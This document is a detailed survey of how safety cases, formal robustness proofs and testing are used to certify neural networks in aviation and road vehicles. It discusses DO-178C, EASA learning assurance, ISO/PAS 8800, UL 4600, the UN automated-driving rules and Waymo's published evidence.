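The guidance also cites the verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks as an example of formal evidence. Bak and Tran later found near-collisions caused by the same networks. A team following AMLAS might have caught the problem at stage 2 by simulating a system that meets the proposed requirements and checking whether it avoids other aircraft. This would have worked only if the team had chosen scenarios that exposed the problem.

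Following the whole method takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

### Rerunning proofs when the system changes

A safety case that cites a proof about a network goes out of date when engineers retrain the network. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) argues that if engineers write the case in a formal language, a program can identify which parts a change affects. Other researchers have connected proof tools directly to safety cases.

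Yan and colleagues start from a diagram-like model of a robot's software. An engineer enters each requirement into a template, and a program turns it into a formal statement, sends it to a suitable proof tool and places the result in the safety case. If the software model changes but the requirements don't, updating the safety case takes no manual work. The researchers tried this on four small robot models. Where people had earlier written formal statements by hand, the generated ones led to the same verdicts.

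Excluding the proofs, the automated steps took less than 0.7 seconds per robot. Filling in a template took 5 to 10 minutes per requirement, but saved 3 to 10 minutes of writing a formal statement and a minute or two of updating the case. The first run therefore saves little time, and the benefit comes from later runs.

Automating the proof of a requirement does not improve the requirement. One of the four robots delivers mail to eight offices, and a requirement limits the chance of its battery running out at each office to less than 50 per cent. The tool proved this for all eight offices and added the result to the assurance case. But a robot that was certain to run out of power somewhere could also pass if the chance was one in eight at each office.

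*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, built for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. When an engineer saves changes to the file of properties, the tool reruns a program that calculates probabilities and redraws the GSN argument. The new argument has one goal for each property, so it does not address whether the list of properties is complete. Results from the team's other proof tool still have to be linked by hand. The researchers plan to add phases for monitoring the robot in use and managing later changes, and leave learned components to future work.

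For the steering network, a similar tool could rerun the proof of B and the simulated laps after each retraining. D is harder to automate. The new weights could change whether real fog affects the steering the way blended fog does, so engineers would have to run the new network on the real photographs and judge the comparison again.

### Paper safety and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, wrote that the case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). According to his review, the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

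Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other work that the format encourages such mistakes. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*. A regulator who reads their argument may then adopt the same way of thinking instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

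The fog study shows where bias could enter. The researchers had a good reason to judge networks by average steering error instead of the worst single image, but a team that only wanted its network to pass would have been tempted to make the same choice.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection to safety cases, but reject some others, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development. They add that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities are effective either. In *NYTimes* (2014), a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin asks why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs would not suffer from the same bias. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks abandoning safety cases would remove the bias, but it does not show that safety cases are free of it. Countercases are a more useful response because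 they give someone the job of finding evidence that the system is unsafe. They would probably help less if managers who wanted the system approved chose both the team writing the safety case and the team writing the countercase.

### Numbers for confidence

Another criticism concerns attempts to calculate how much confidence a case justifies. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined 12 techniques, which their proponents usually supported with one example that gave a plausible answer. When Graydon and Holloway altered these examples, they found that every technique could produce implausible answers. They know of little evidence that any proposed technique would be trustworthy in practice.

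Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their arguments are a much simpler case. They check that the reasoning is sound before assigning any probabilities. If every step is deductive and the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is at least the product of the confidence in each subclaim. If the subclaims may depend on one another, engineers can instead add up the doubts about each subclaim.

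If confidence in each of the five fog subclaims is 95 per cent, their product is 77 per cent, and adding up the five doubts instead gives a lower bound of 75 per cent. A perfect proof that made B certain would raise the product only to 81 per cent. If confidence in D were 50 per cent, making B certain would raise the product only from 41 to 43 per cent, so an engineer would gain far more from photographs of real fog than from a better verifier.

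These calculations are valid, but they do not fully answer the criticism, because someone still has to supply the 95 per cent figure. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby present a newer method that accounts for how far subclaims depend on each other. It can improve how engineers combine their judgements, but it cannot show that the judgements are right. They also argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single number can express the confidence a case provides. The numbers are more reliable for identifying which subclaim needs work than for estimating the probability that the car is safe.

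## How aviation rules argue for learned components

Companies that make airliner software rarely write a full assurance case for it. They show the regulator that they have met the objectives of DO-178C, and usually nobody writes down why meeting them makes the software safe enough. Anyone who wants to use a robustness proof in an aircraft has to show how it supports that unwritten argument, or how it fits the rules that Europe is drafting for learned components.

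### The argument behind DO-178C

Engineers start with the aircraft's functions and work out the worst that could happen if each one failed. The severity of that outcome sets the design assurance level of the software that performs the function. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, how many of those need an independent check, and how thoroughly tests must exercise the code.

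| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition that can change a decision in the code |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

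The objectives concern how people plan, write, check and record the software, and none of them asks for a failure rate. Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA, set out to reconstruct the missing argument in *Explicate '78* (2015). In outline, it goes something like this:

1. The software requirements capture what the aircraft needs from the software.
2. Each later stage, from detailed requirements to machine code, agrees with the stage before it.
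3. Tests based on the requirements show that the code does what they ask, and coverage measurements expose code that serves no requirement.
4. So the software does what the aircraft needs and nothing else that matters, with a degree of confidence that suits its level.

In Toulmin's terms, the warrant is that teams who do all this rarely leave a dangerous fault behind. Its backing is decades of airline service in which such software has seldom caused an accident. That record comes from handwritten programs, so even if a team found a way to meet every objective for a neural network, the record would be little evidence that the network is safe.

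### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, a supplement that appeared with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers use formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. Airbus had already done something similar for parts of the A380's software, where engineers proved properties of individual functions instead of testing them one by one. DO-333 attaches conditions:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound.
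- Developers must state and justify every assumption behind the analysis.
- If they rely on a tool's answers without checking them, they must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use.
- If they prove something about the source code and want to skip tests of the machine code, they must show that the compiler preserves the property.
- Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory.

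EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, takes a similar position on AI tools that engineers use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. An AI system that writes proofs could therefore go without qualification if a separate program checks every proof, although the checking program would then probably need to be qualified.

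Proofs also do not produce coverage figures, so DO-333 instead requires developers to show that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that there is no unintended data flow between parts of the program, and that there is no surplus code.

A small function shows why this works for ordinary software. Suppose the function must limit a command to between −10 and 10. Three requirements define it: return the command if it lies in the range, return −10 if it is lower, and return 10 if it is higher. Together they fix the output for every input, so once someone has proved that the function meets all three, testing its logic cannot reveal an error.

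A robustness property specifies very little of a network's behavior by comparison. A network that always steered straight ahead would satisfy the fog property. The conditions on data flow and surplus code are also hard to apply, because nobody can say which connections in a network are unintended or which weights are surplus.

The main obstacle is therefore the lack of complete requirements. A verifier can satisfy the conditions on notation and soundness, at least if it accounts for rounding. A network that imitates a reference, as the ACAS Xu networks imitate a table, comes closer to fitting DO-333 because the reference defines the correct output for every input. Engineers would then have to justify the reference by other means.

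### Learning assurance

EASA calls its alternative *learning assurance*. Traditional software development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed vision systems for aircraft, turned the V into a W by adding steps for collecting data, training the model and verifying what it learned. Engineers then convert the trained model into what EASA calls the inference model, the program that will run on the aircraft, and verify it again.

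EASA's 2024 concept paper separates two properties that researchers often group together as robustness. *Stability* concerns ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, while *robustness* concerns adverse conditions, including snow and fog, inputs from outside the operational design domain, and inputs designed to fool the network. One objective requires applicants to "perform and document the verification of the stability of the trained model" over the whole operational design domain, and another uses the same wording for "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". The paper later sets both objectives for the inference model too.

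EASA also asks whether the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that engineers would get much the same network if they replaced some of the data, mislabelled a few examples or started training from different random values. A robustness proof can't show this, because it covers only one set of weights.

Taken literally, the demand for stability over the *whole* domain calls for something like global robustness, which verifiers can establish for a network with five inputs but not for one that reads camera images. EASA anticipates much weaker evidence, from a set of verification cases that includes ordinary situations, edge cases and corner cases. Applicants have to argue that these cases represent the rest of the domain.

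For performance, EASA expects tests to cover all pairs of domain parameters. Suppose engineers describe a domain with ten parameters, such as rain, sun angle and runway slope, and divide each into five ranges. There are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, so fewer than a hundred well-chosen tests can satisfy the criterion, whereas testing every full combination of the ten parameters would take almost 10 million. A network that fails only when low sun, a wet surface and a steep slope coincide could still pass these tests.

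The concept paper calls formal methods promising for the robustness objective, but adds that with current research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It suggests using a verifier to search for inputs that make the network fail, then retraining the network on them. This is sensible, but it uses the verifier to find failures rather than to prove robustness.

EASA expects more of formal methods at a later stage, when applicants must show that converting and optimising the trained model has not damaged its properties. It says that specific verification methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary" at that stage. This makes sense in light of DO-333, because the trained model is a complete specification for the installed one, which should produce the same output within a tolerance. The trained model itself has no such specification, since nobody can write down the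 right steering command for every image.

The two kinds of proof also combine neatly. Let f be the trained model and g the installed one. Suppose one proof shows that f moves by at most δ from its output at x₀ for any input in the verified set, and another shows that f and g never differ by more than τ on that set. Then, for every x in the set,

|g(x) − g(x₀)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − g(x₀)| ≤ δ + 2τ.

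If the permitted change is 0.012 and the verifier proves δ = 0.010, conversion may alter each output by at most 0.001. A property proved with no margin may no longer hold once engineers install the network. EASA says existing guidance doesn't cover graphics processors, whose operations may interfere with each other in complex ways and may not always run in the same order.

Most of learning assurance concerns data and training rather than the finished network. EASA says in its conference paper that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. A defender of the strong claim could point out that a proved property holds inside the verified set however the network was trained. But the quality of the training data greatly affects how the network behaves outside that set, and whether it performed well at x₀ in the first place.

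### From guidance to proposed rules

The concept papers are guidance, and EASA has begun turning them into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes an aim of encouraging "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

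The proposal is general and doesn't by itself explain how an aircraft manufacturer can get a network approved. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but by late July its consultation list showed only two numbered proposals for the year, one about aerodromes and one about environmental protection. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the second AI proposal as a future step, and EASA had yet to respond to comments on the first. There is no sign that the second proposal has appeared since.

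EASA's guidance sorts AI systems by how much authority they have, a scale separate from the design assurance levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA's website still had only the proposed version.

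Level 3 makes the question about proofs more pressing. A pilot who supervises a network can make a bad output harmless by ignoring it. EASA is careful not to rely too much on this, warning that operators may trust a system too much or too little and that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Without a pilot, that protection is gone, so the evidence about the network or its monitor has to be stronger.

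### A draft standard that stops at level C

Rules of this kind usually point to an industry standard for the technical detail. For learned components, that standard is supposed to be ED-324/ARP6983, which the European body EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are writing together. The draft its developers presented in August 2025 covered only supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. It required that the models not change in service and limited them to design assurance level C at most. Publication was planned for the end of 2026. In mid-November, *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) still listed ED-324 among "emerging standards", and there is no sign that it has been published since.

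Level C is for functions whose failure would have major effects, such as a sharp increase in the crew's workload or some injuries to passengers. The usual limit for such failures is one per 100,000 flight hours. (DO-178C doesn't translate software levels into failure rates, so this is only a rough guide.) By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours. That is a lot of hours but feasible, whereas demonstrating the limit for catastrophic failures is not.

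The draft excludes learned components from levels A and B, where proofs are most valuable because testing can't provide enough evidence. At level C, a developer can do a good deal with tests alone. At least for now, the draft also bases the limit on the kind of component rather than on how much evidence there is for it, so a network with a complete proof of a well-chosen property faces the same limit as one with no proof.

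The limit may reflect a decision to publish the easier part first, and a standard is only one way to satisfy a regulator, so the limit shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, EASA seems to share the caution, since its 2024 concept paper restricts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled examples, to level D as a first step. Designers can also still use a level C network in a more critical function by pairing it with a level A monitor.

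### Proofs about bearings and airframe stress

Two industrial efforts suggest what proofs can contribute at the undemanding end of this scale. In the ForMuLA project, which ended with a report in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a wrong estimate doesn't affect the controls of an aircraft in flight.

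Because the network's inputs are sensor readings and not pixels, engineers can demand more than stability under noise. For example, they can require that the estimate never rises as the bearing gets more worn. If x₀ is a set of sensor readings and x is the same set with one wear indicator higher, the property is

f(x) ≤ f(x₀).

A network whose estimates didn't depend on the wear indicator would also satisfy this, so engineers still need the properties that link ranges of readings to ranges of estimates.

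EASA's summary reports that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, produced evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, all of which are objectives in the concept paper. ForMuLA was a research contract, so this evidence did not amount to approval. Properties around individual readings leave most of the domain uncovered, and the summary says the tools need further development to handle models with many inputs. Size is not the obstacle for networks of this type, since the VNN-COMP winner settled every instance that used the Collins networks. It found counterexamples in some of those instances, so engineers shouldn't assume that a trained network has the sensible properties they write down.

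Airbus researchers have worked on *surrogate* networks, which quickly approximate a slow engineering simulation. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues studied one that predicts the stress in an aircraft part from the loads on it. They asked whether small errors in the loads could shift any predicted stress by more than a set tolerance. They ran several verification methods in sequence, so that fast methods dealt with the easy cases and slow ones handled only the remainder.

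The saving can be large. Suppose a complete verifier takes ten minutes for each of 1,000 load cases, or 167 hours in total. If a quick search finds counterexamples for 100 cases and simple bounds prove another 700, the complete verifier takes 33 hours for the remaining 200.

These proofs count towards EASA's stability objective, but again only around chosen points. They do not establish accuracy, so a surrogate that underestimated every stress by a third could still pass.

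An earlier Airbus project dealt with accuracy directly. In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020), Ducoffe and colleagues studied a surrogate network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. Since only underestimates are dangerous, they shifted the network's output upwards and calculated the remaining probability of an underestimate.

In a simple version of the idea, engineers run the slow simulation on n random cases, find the largest amount by which the network falls short, and add that amount to every future output. The chance that a new case still comes out too low is then below p with confidence 1 − e<sup>−pn</sup>, so 300,000 cases give 95 per cent confidence in a rate below one in 100,000. The formula is the same as for failure-free running, but engineers can run these cases on a computer on the ground. The guarantee holds only if future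 cases come from the same distribution as the simulated ones and the simulation models real brakes accurately.

This fits EASA's objective on generalisation, which concerns how well performance on known data carries over to new data. It is weaker than a proof because it allows rare exceptions, but it may be more useful in practice. A small variation in a predicted stress is usually harmless, whereas it is hazardous for an aircraft to need more runway than its crew expects.

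### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The Overarching Properties offer a different route. The FAA, NASA and industry experts developed them as a possible alternative to long lists of objectives, and Holloway explains them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). An applicant has to show three things, usually with an explicit assurance case:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to what people actually want.
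- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the defined behaviour doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

The properties don't mention source code or coverage, so they don't rule out a neural network from the start. A robustness proof can be evidence for correctness if robustness is part of the defined behaviour and the verified set covers the foreseeable conditions, but it isn't evidence for intent. Developers can't define exactly how a pedestrian detector should behave, so intent is likely to be the hardest of the three properties for them to show.

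Innocuity is difficult to show because a network's unwanted behavior is spread over the same weights as its useful behavior, whereas engineers can identify a surplus function in ordinary software and show that it never runs. A proof covering every possible input could bound the effect of anything unwanted the network had learned, for instance by showing that the steering command never exceeds a safe limit. But a line of ordinary code that caps the command at that limit achieves the same thing and is far easier to verify.

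The FAA has been slower than EASA to write rules specifically for AI. Under its 2024 roadmap, applicants begin with lower-risk uses and the agency extends its methods as it gains experience. The FAA also intends to work within the existing certification system and draw on industry standards, so the delay to ED-324/ARP6983 is a problem for it as well as for EASA. The FAA is nonetheless looking further ahead than the draft standard. For example, Paul and colleagues analysed a hypothetical level A runway alignment system for the agency.

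### What regulators have accepted so far

There appears to be no public record of EASA or the FAA certifying a neural network for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Learned systems are entering aviation in less critical roles. At the November 2026 event that Corry describes, organisations including the airline association IATA and the Austrian air traffic controller Austro Control discussed moving AI prototypes from simulation into live airport and airspace operations. Other exhibitors showed tools that forecast delays or catch errors when pilots read instructions back. A panel there treated AI certification as an unsolved problem.

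The cockpit systems on show are similarly modest. Ryan reports that EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition in September. One finalist organises information and compares options for the crew, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides. In all these uses, people can intervene before a software error causes an accident, so a regulator can accept the software without first deciding how far to rely on a proof about it.

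Regulators have accepted at least one safety-critical system whose behaviour nobody wrote by hand. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists a March 2025 regulation as part of its work to permit ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, in European airspace. A computer calculated the system's table of scores from a model of how aircraft encounters unfold. The table is too big for anyone to read through, but engineers can look up the entries behind any piece of advice and recalculate them from the model. They can't check a neural network's weights this way, even if they have proved many properties of the network.

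## How automotive standards argue for learned components

Several overlapping standards apply to a neural network in a car. One covers parts that malfunction, another covers designs that work as intended but aren't good enough, and newer ones cover AI and driverless operation. Most require an explicit safety argument, which gives carmakers a more obvious place to cite a robustness proof than aircraft makers have under DO-178C.

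### Malfunctions and inadequate designs

ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, whether from a random hardware fault, such as a memory cell that flips, or a systematic fault, such as a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, which sets how rigorous development must be. For software units at levels C and D, the standard rates formal verification "recommended" and inspection "highly recommended".

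ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. It calls the design weakness behind such harm a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstances that expose the weakness a *triggering condition*.

Suppose a camera-based detector misses a stop sign half hidden by a branch. If a memory fault had changed one of the network's weights, ISO 26262 would apply, because the network would have malfunctioned by departing from its design. More likely, the hardware correctly computes the output the weights imply, but the weights handle half-hidden signs badly because the training images contained few of them. The weights are the design of a trained network, so this failure is not a malfunction and falls under ISO 21448 instead. Most failures of learned components resemble this one.

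ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. A verifier can help with the unknown scenarios because a counterexample can reveal a hazard that testers missed. But engineers run verifiers only on conditions they have thought of, so verification won't find hazards that arise only under other conditions.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) illustrates its scope with an AI system that estimates a battery's charge. The AI system and its models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while the complete vehicle function and the parts without AI stay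 under ISO 26262.

ISO concedes that uses of AI vary too much and change too quickly for it to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptable, so it asks each project to build its own assurance argument that the AI causes no unreasonable risk. A developer who wants to cite a robustness proof therefore has to choose which property to prove and justify that choice.

Robustness is one of several safety-related properties that a safety argument can use. ISO takes these properties from its general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, which also covers reliability, resilience, controllability and predictability. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers combine them with the hazard analysis and a definition of the possible inputs to derive requirements for the AI system. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as maintaining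 performance under *any* circumstances, so thousands of proofs about tiny changes to stored images would be very weak evidence of it.

The specification requires evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and grounds for confidence that it does nothing unintended. Developers must test each component that can run alone, then the integrated system. Because testing is compulsory at both levels, developers can add proofs but can't use them to replace tests, whereas DO-333 sometimes allows this. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, sets out how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, according to the survey in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025).

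*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers a vehicle in which a large language model delays a steering command, and finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. A robustness property that relates only inputs to outputs doesn't constrain timing, so a model that steers correctly but too late could still satisfy it.

### From missed stop signs to a score

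The British Standards Institution (BSI) published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for a network that detects road signs. Hawkins, who also led the work on AMLAS, follows one safety requirement from the vehicle down to the network and assumes that ISO 26262 deals with hardware faults.

| Level | Requirement or result | What someone has to justify |
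|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a set number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | That this number is acceptable |
| Detector | Finds stop signs within 80 m in 95% of frames, places them within 1.2 m and rarely reports one that isn't there | That the rest of the car can cope with the remaining errors |
| Network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | That this score ensures the detector's requirements |
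| Network in varied conditions | The same score across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | That the list includes what matters on the road |
| Verification | The score holds up to a haze strength of 0.5 | That haze resembles fog, and that 0.5 is thick enough |

Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1. It combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how well its boxes match the signs' true positions.

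The 95 per cent requirement shows that a specification can be flawed before anyone tries to prove that a detector meets it. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 80 m in four seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second captures each sign in 40 frames. A detector that misses two scattered frames per sign scores 95 per cent and still sees each sign in 38 frames. But a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear, and never finds the twentieth, also scores 95 per cent. If engineers calculate the percentage across all signs, the requirement allows both detectors, even though the second could let the car drive through a stop sign.

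The requirement about false reports is ambiguous. When there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that it must report no sign at least 99 per cent of the time, but it could also mean that it must never report a sign with more than 99 per cent confidence. On the first reading, a camera taking ten frames a second could produce a false report every ten seconds on average, and the rest of the system would have to filter out these reports. An engineer writing the requirement for a verifier would have to choose a reading, which would be useful even if the proof failed.

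The data need justification too. Hawkins uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign from German roads for a car that will drive in Britain, after removing signs that Britain doesn't use. He also requires images of every viable combination of four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage. There are 1,728 combinations in all, so one image of each for all 43 types would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations can't occur, but the real images still include too little heavy rain, so Hawkins adds synthetic images.

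### Where a proof could enter

In the last step, people who didn't develop the network assemble a separate set of images, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. They then find out how strong a disturbance must be before the network fails its requirements. Hawkins uses DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification, and reports that the chosen network keeps its score up to a haze strength of 0.5. He doesn't say whether tests or proofs support that figure.

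A proof would work well here because haze has only one parameter, its strength. For each image, a verifier could try to prove that the network finds the sign at every strength from 0 to 0.5. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on would leave the strengths in between unchecked, and in the steering study some of the largest errors occurred at intermediate strengths. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the verifier proves the property for 920, refutes it for 30 and runs out of time on 50. The network then finds the sign in at least 92 per cent of the images, even if the worst strength in the range is chosen separately for each image.

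Mean average precision differs from that figure because it also depends on false reports and the positions of the boxes. DeepCert is designed for classifiers, which label an image without locating anything in it, so a proof about the label would not show that the sign's reported position is within 1.2 m of its true position. Hawkins's example also uses a YOLO detector, which typically has millions of parameters, so a verifier might return "unknown" for many images.

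Even a complete set of proofs would leave most of the table's right-hand column unsettled. Hawkins uses image haze to represent fog, so someone has to compare the two. He also wants the network to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, and checking this requires data about human drivers. If the network falls short, engineers can restrict the car to lighter fog, but the car then has to recognise when the fog is too thick, and whatever measures the fog becomes part of the trusted base.

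### Prompts for what people forget

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires an explicit safety case for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of prompts, or topics for the safety case to address, along with common mistakes, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. Developers must address the mandatory prompts but can leave out others if they explain why.

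The prompts help a team notice what it has forgotten to include in its safety case, which proofs can't do. A team that has thought only about weather might read a prompt about different road users and realise that its training images include nobody in a wheelchair. But the prompts are based on past experience, so they can't cover a problem that nobody has encountered.

UL 4600 therefore also calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that test the safety case's claims while the product is in use. If the case assumes the car misses at most one sign in 1,000 and the fleet misses three in 1,000, the case is wrong even if nobody has crashed. For a network with a robustness proof, a good indicator would be how often the camera delivers images outside the verified set. An independent assessor, who can work for the company, has to review the case.

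BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) reproduces ISO/TS 5083, which covers the whole automated driving system and has an annex applying ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as extending ISO 26262 to cars whose driver is no longer the fallback. If a monitor rejects an image as too foggy, a supervised car can ask the driver to take over, but a driverless one has to find somewhere safe to stop using the same fogged camera.

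### The United Nations regulation

These standards are largely voluntary, but a binding rule is coming. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Countries approved identical rules in two votes under separate treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including Japan and EU countries, must accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates, which each country can choose to turn into law.

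Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) records the receipt of the draft on 28 July and gives countries six months to object. A UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News).

The rules apply to systems that perform the entire driving task within a stated operational design domain, including those that sometimes ask a driver to take over. A manufacturer must submit a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the case must also show that engineers have identified and reduced the hazards and that no unreasonable risk remains. The draft Sidley examined sets no numerical performance requirements, so the manufacturer and the authority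 have to decide what counts as careful driving.

The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and Gardner (2026) notes in *UN Automated Driving Regulation* that no single method is enough. A robustness proof is none of these, so it can support a claim in the safety case but can't secure approval by itself. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) explains that manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. A GlobalAutoRegs record of an earlier UN session describes the rules as relying more on these processes and the safety case than on pass/fail tests.

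Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules. According to documents that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, guidance on interpreting them is due for adoption in March 2027. In September, the UK pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment provision. Japan wants the next phase of work to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such a model need not produce a separate "stop sign" output, so the chain of requirements in BSI's example would have no output to apply to. Engineers could still try to prove limits on the car's steering or braking, but they would have to define when the car must stop in terms of pixels.

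The Netherlands has proposed that regulators check how a company manages its AI, so that they don't have to re-approve every update to a model. This suits networks that change often, but regulators would have to trust the company to redo any robustness proof after each retraining and to act on a bad result.

### What Waymo's safety case rests on

Waymo has published more about its safety case than most of its competitors. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at the company, describes how the case is structured. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Below that, the case addresses hazards from the vehicle's architecture (such as a failed sensor), its driving behaviour, and its day-to-day operation (such as a passenger leaving a door open). The case also has to justify the acceptance criteria that Waymo uses to assess new software releases.

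Waymo has published its method and many results, but not its complete safety case, and it does not quantify how much that case relies on proof, testing and operating record. In the public documents, no main claim depends on a formal proof about a neural network. Waymo may use formal methods internally, but outsiders have no reason to give them any weight.

Developers have to base the decision to release new software on testing, because a new version has no driving record of its own. In 2022, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo simulated its system in 16 reconstructed fatal crashes, as the vehicle responding to someone else's mistake. The system avoided 12 crashes, while a model of an always attentive human driver avoided 10. A difference of two crashes is too small to show that the system is better than such a driver, but it suggests that the two are comparable.

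The operating record is now the strongest public evidence. Waymo had roughly three serious crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, about 95 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. So few crashes could be partly luck, but if such crashes happen independently and the estimate for human drivers is right, we can be 95 per cent confident that Waymo's rate is less than a seventh of the human rate.

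Waymo had nothing like this evidence when it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Matthew Schwall and colleagues at the company reported 65,000 driverless miles up to that September, and 6.1 million miles of automated driving in all. Human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles in Waymo's current comparison, so the company could learn almost nothing about serious crashes from its driverless miles and had to base its early case on testing and supervised driving.

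The record also covers many software versions, so it is more direct evidence for Waymo's process for approving releases than for any particular network. Crash figures also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

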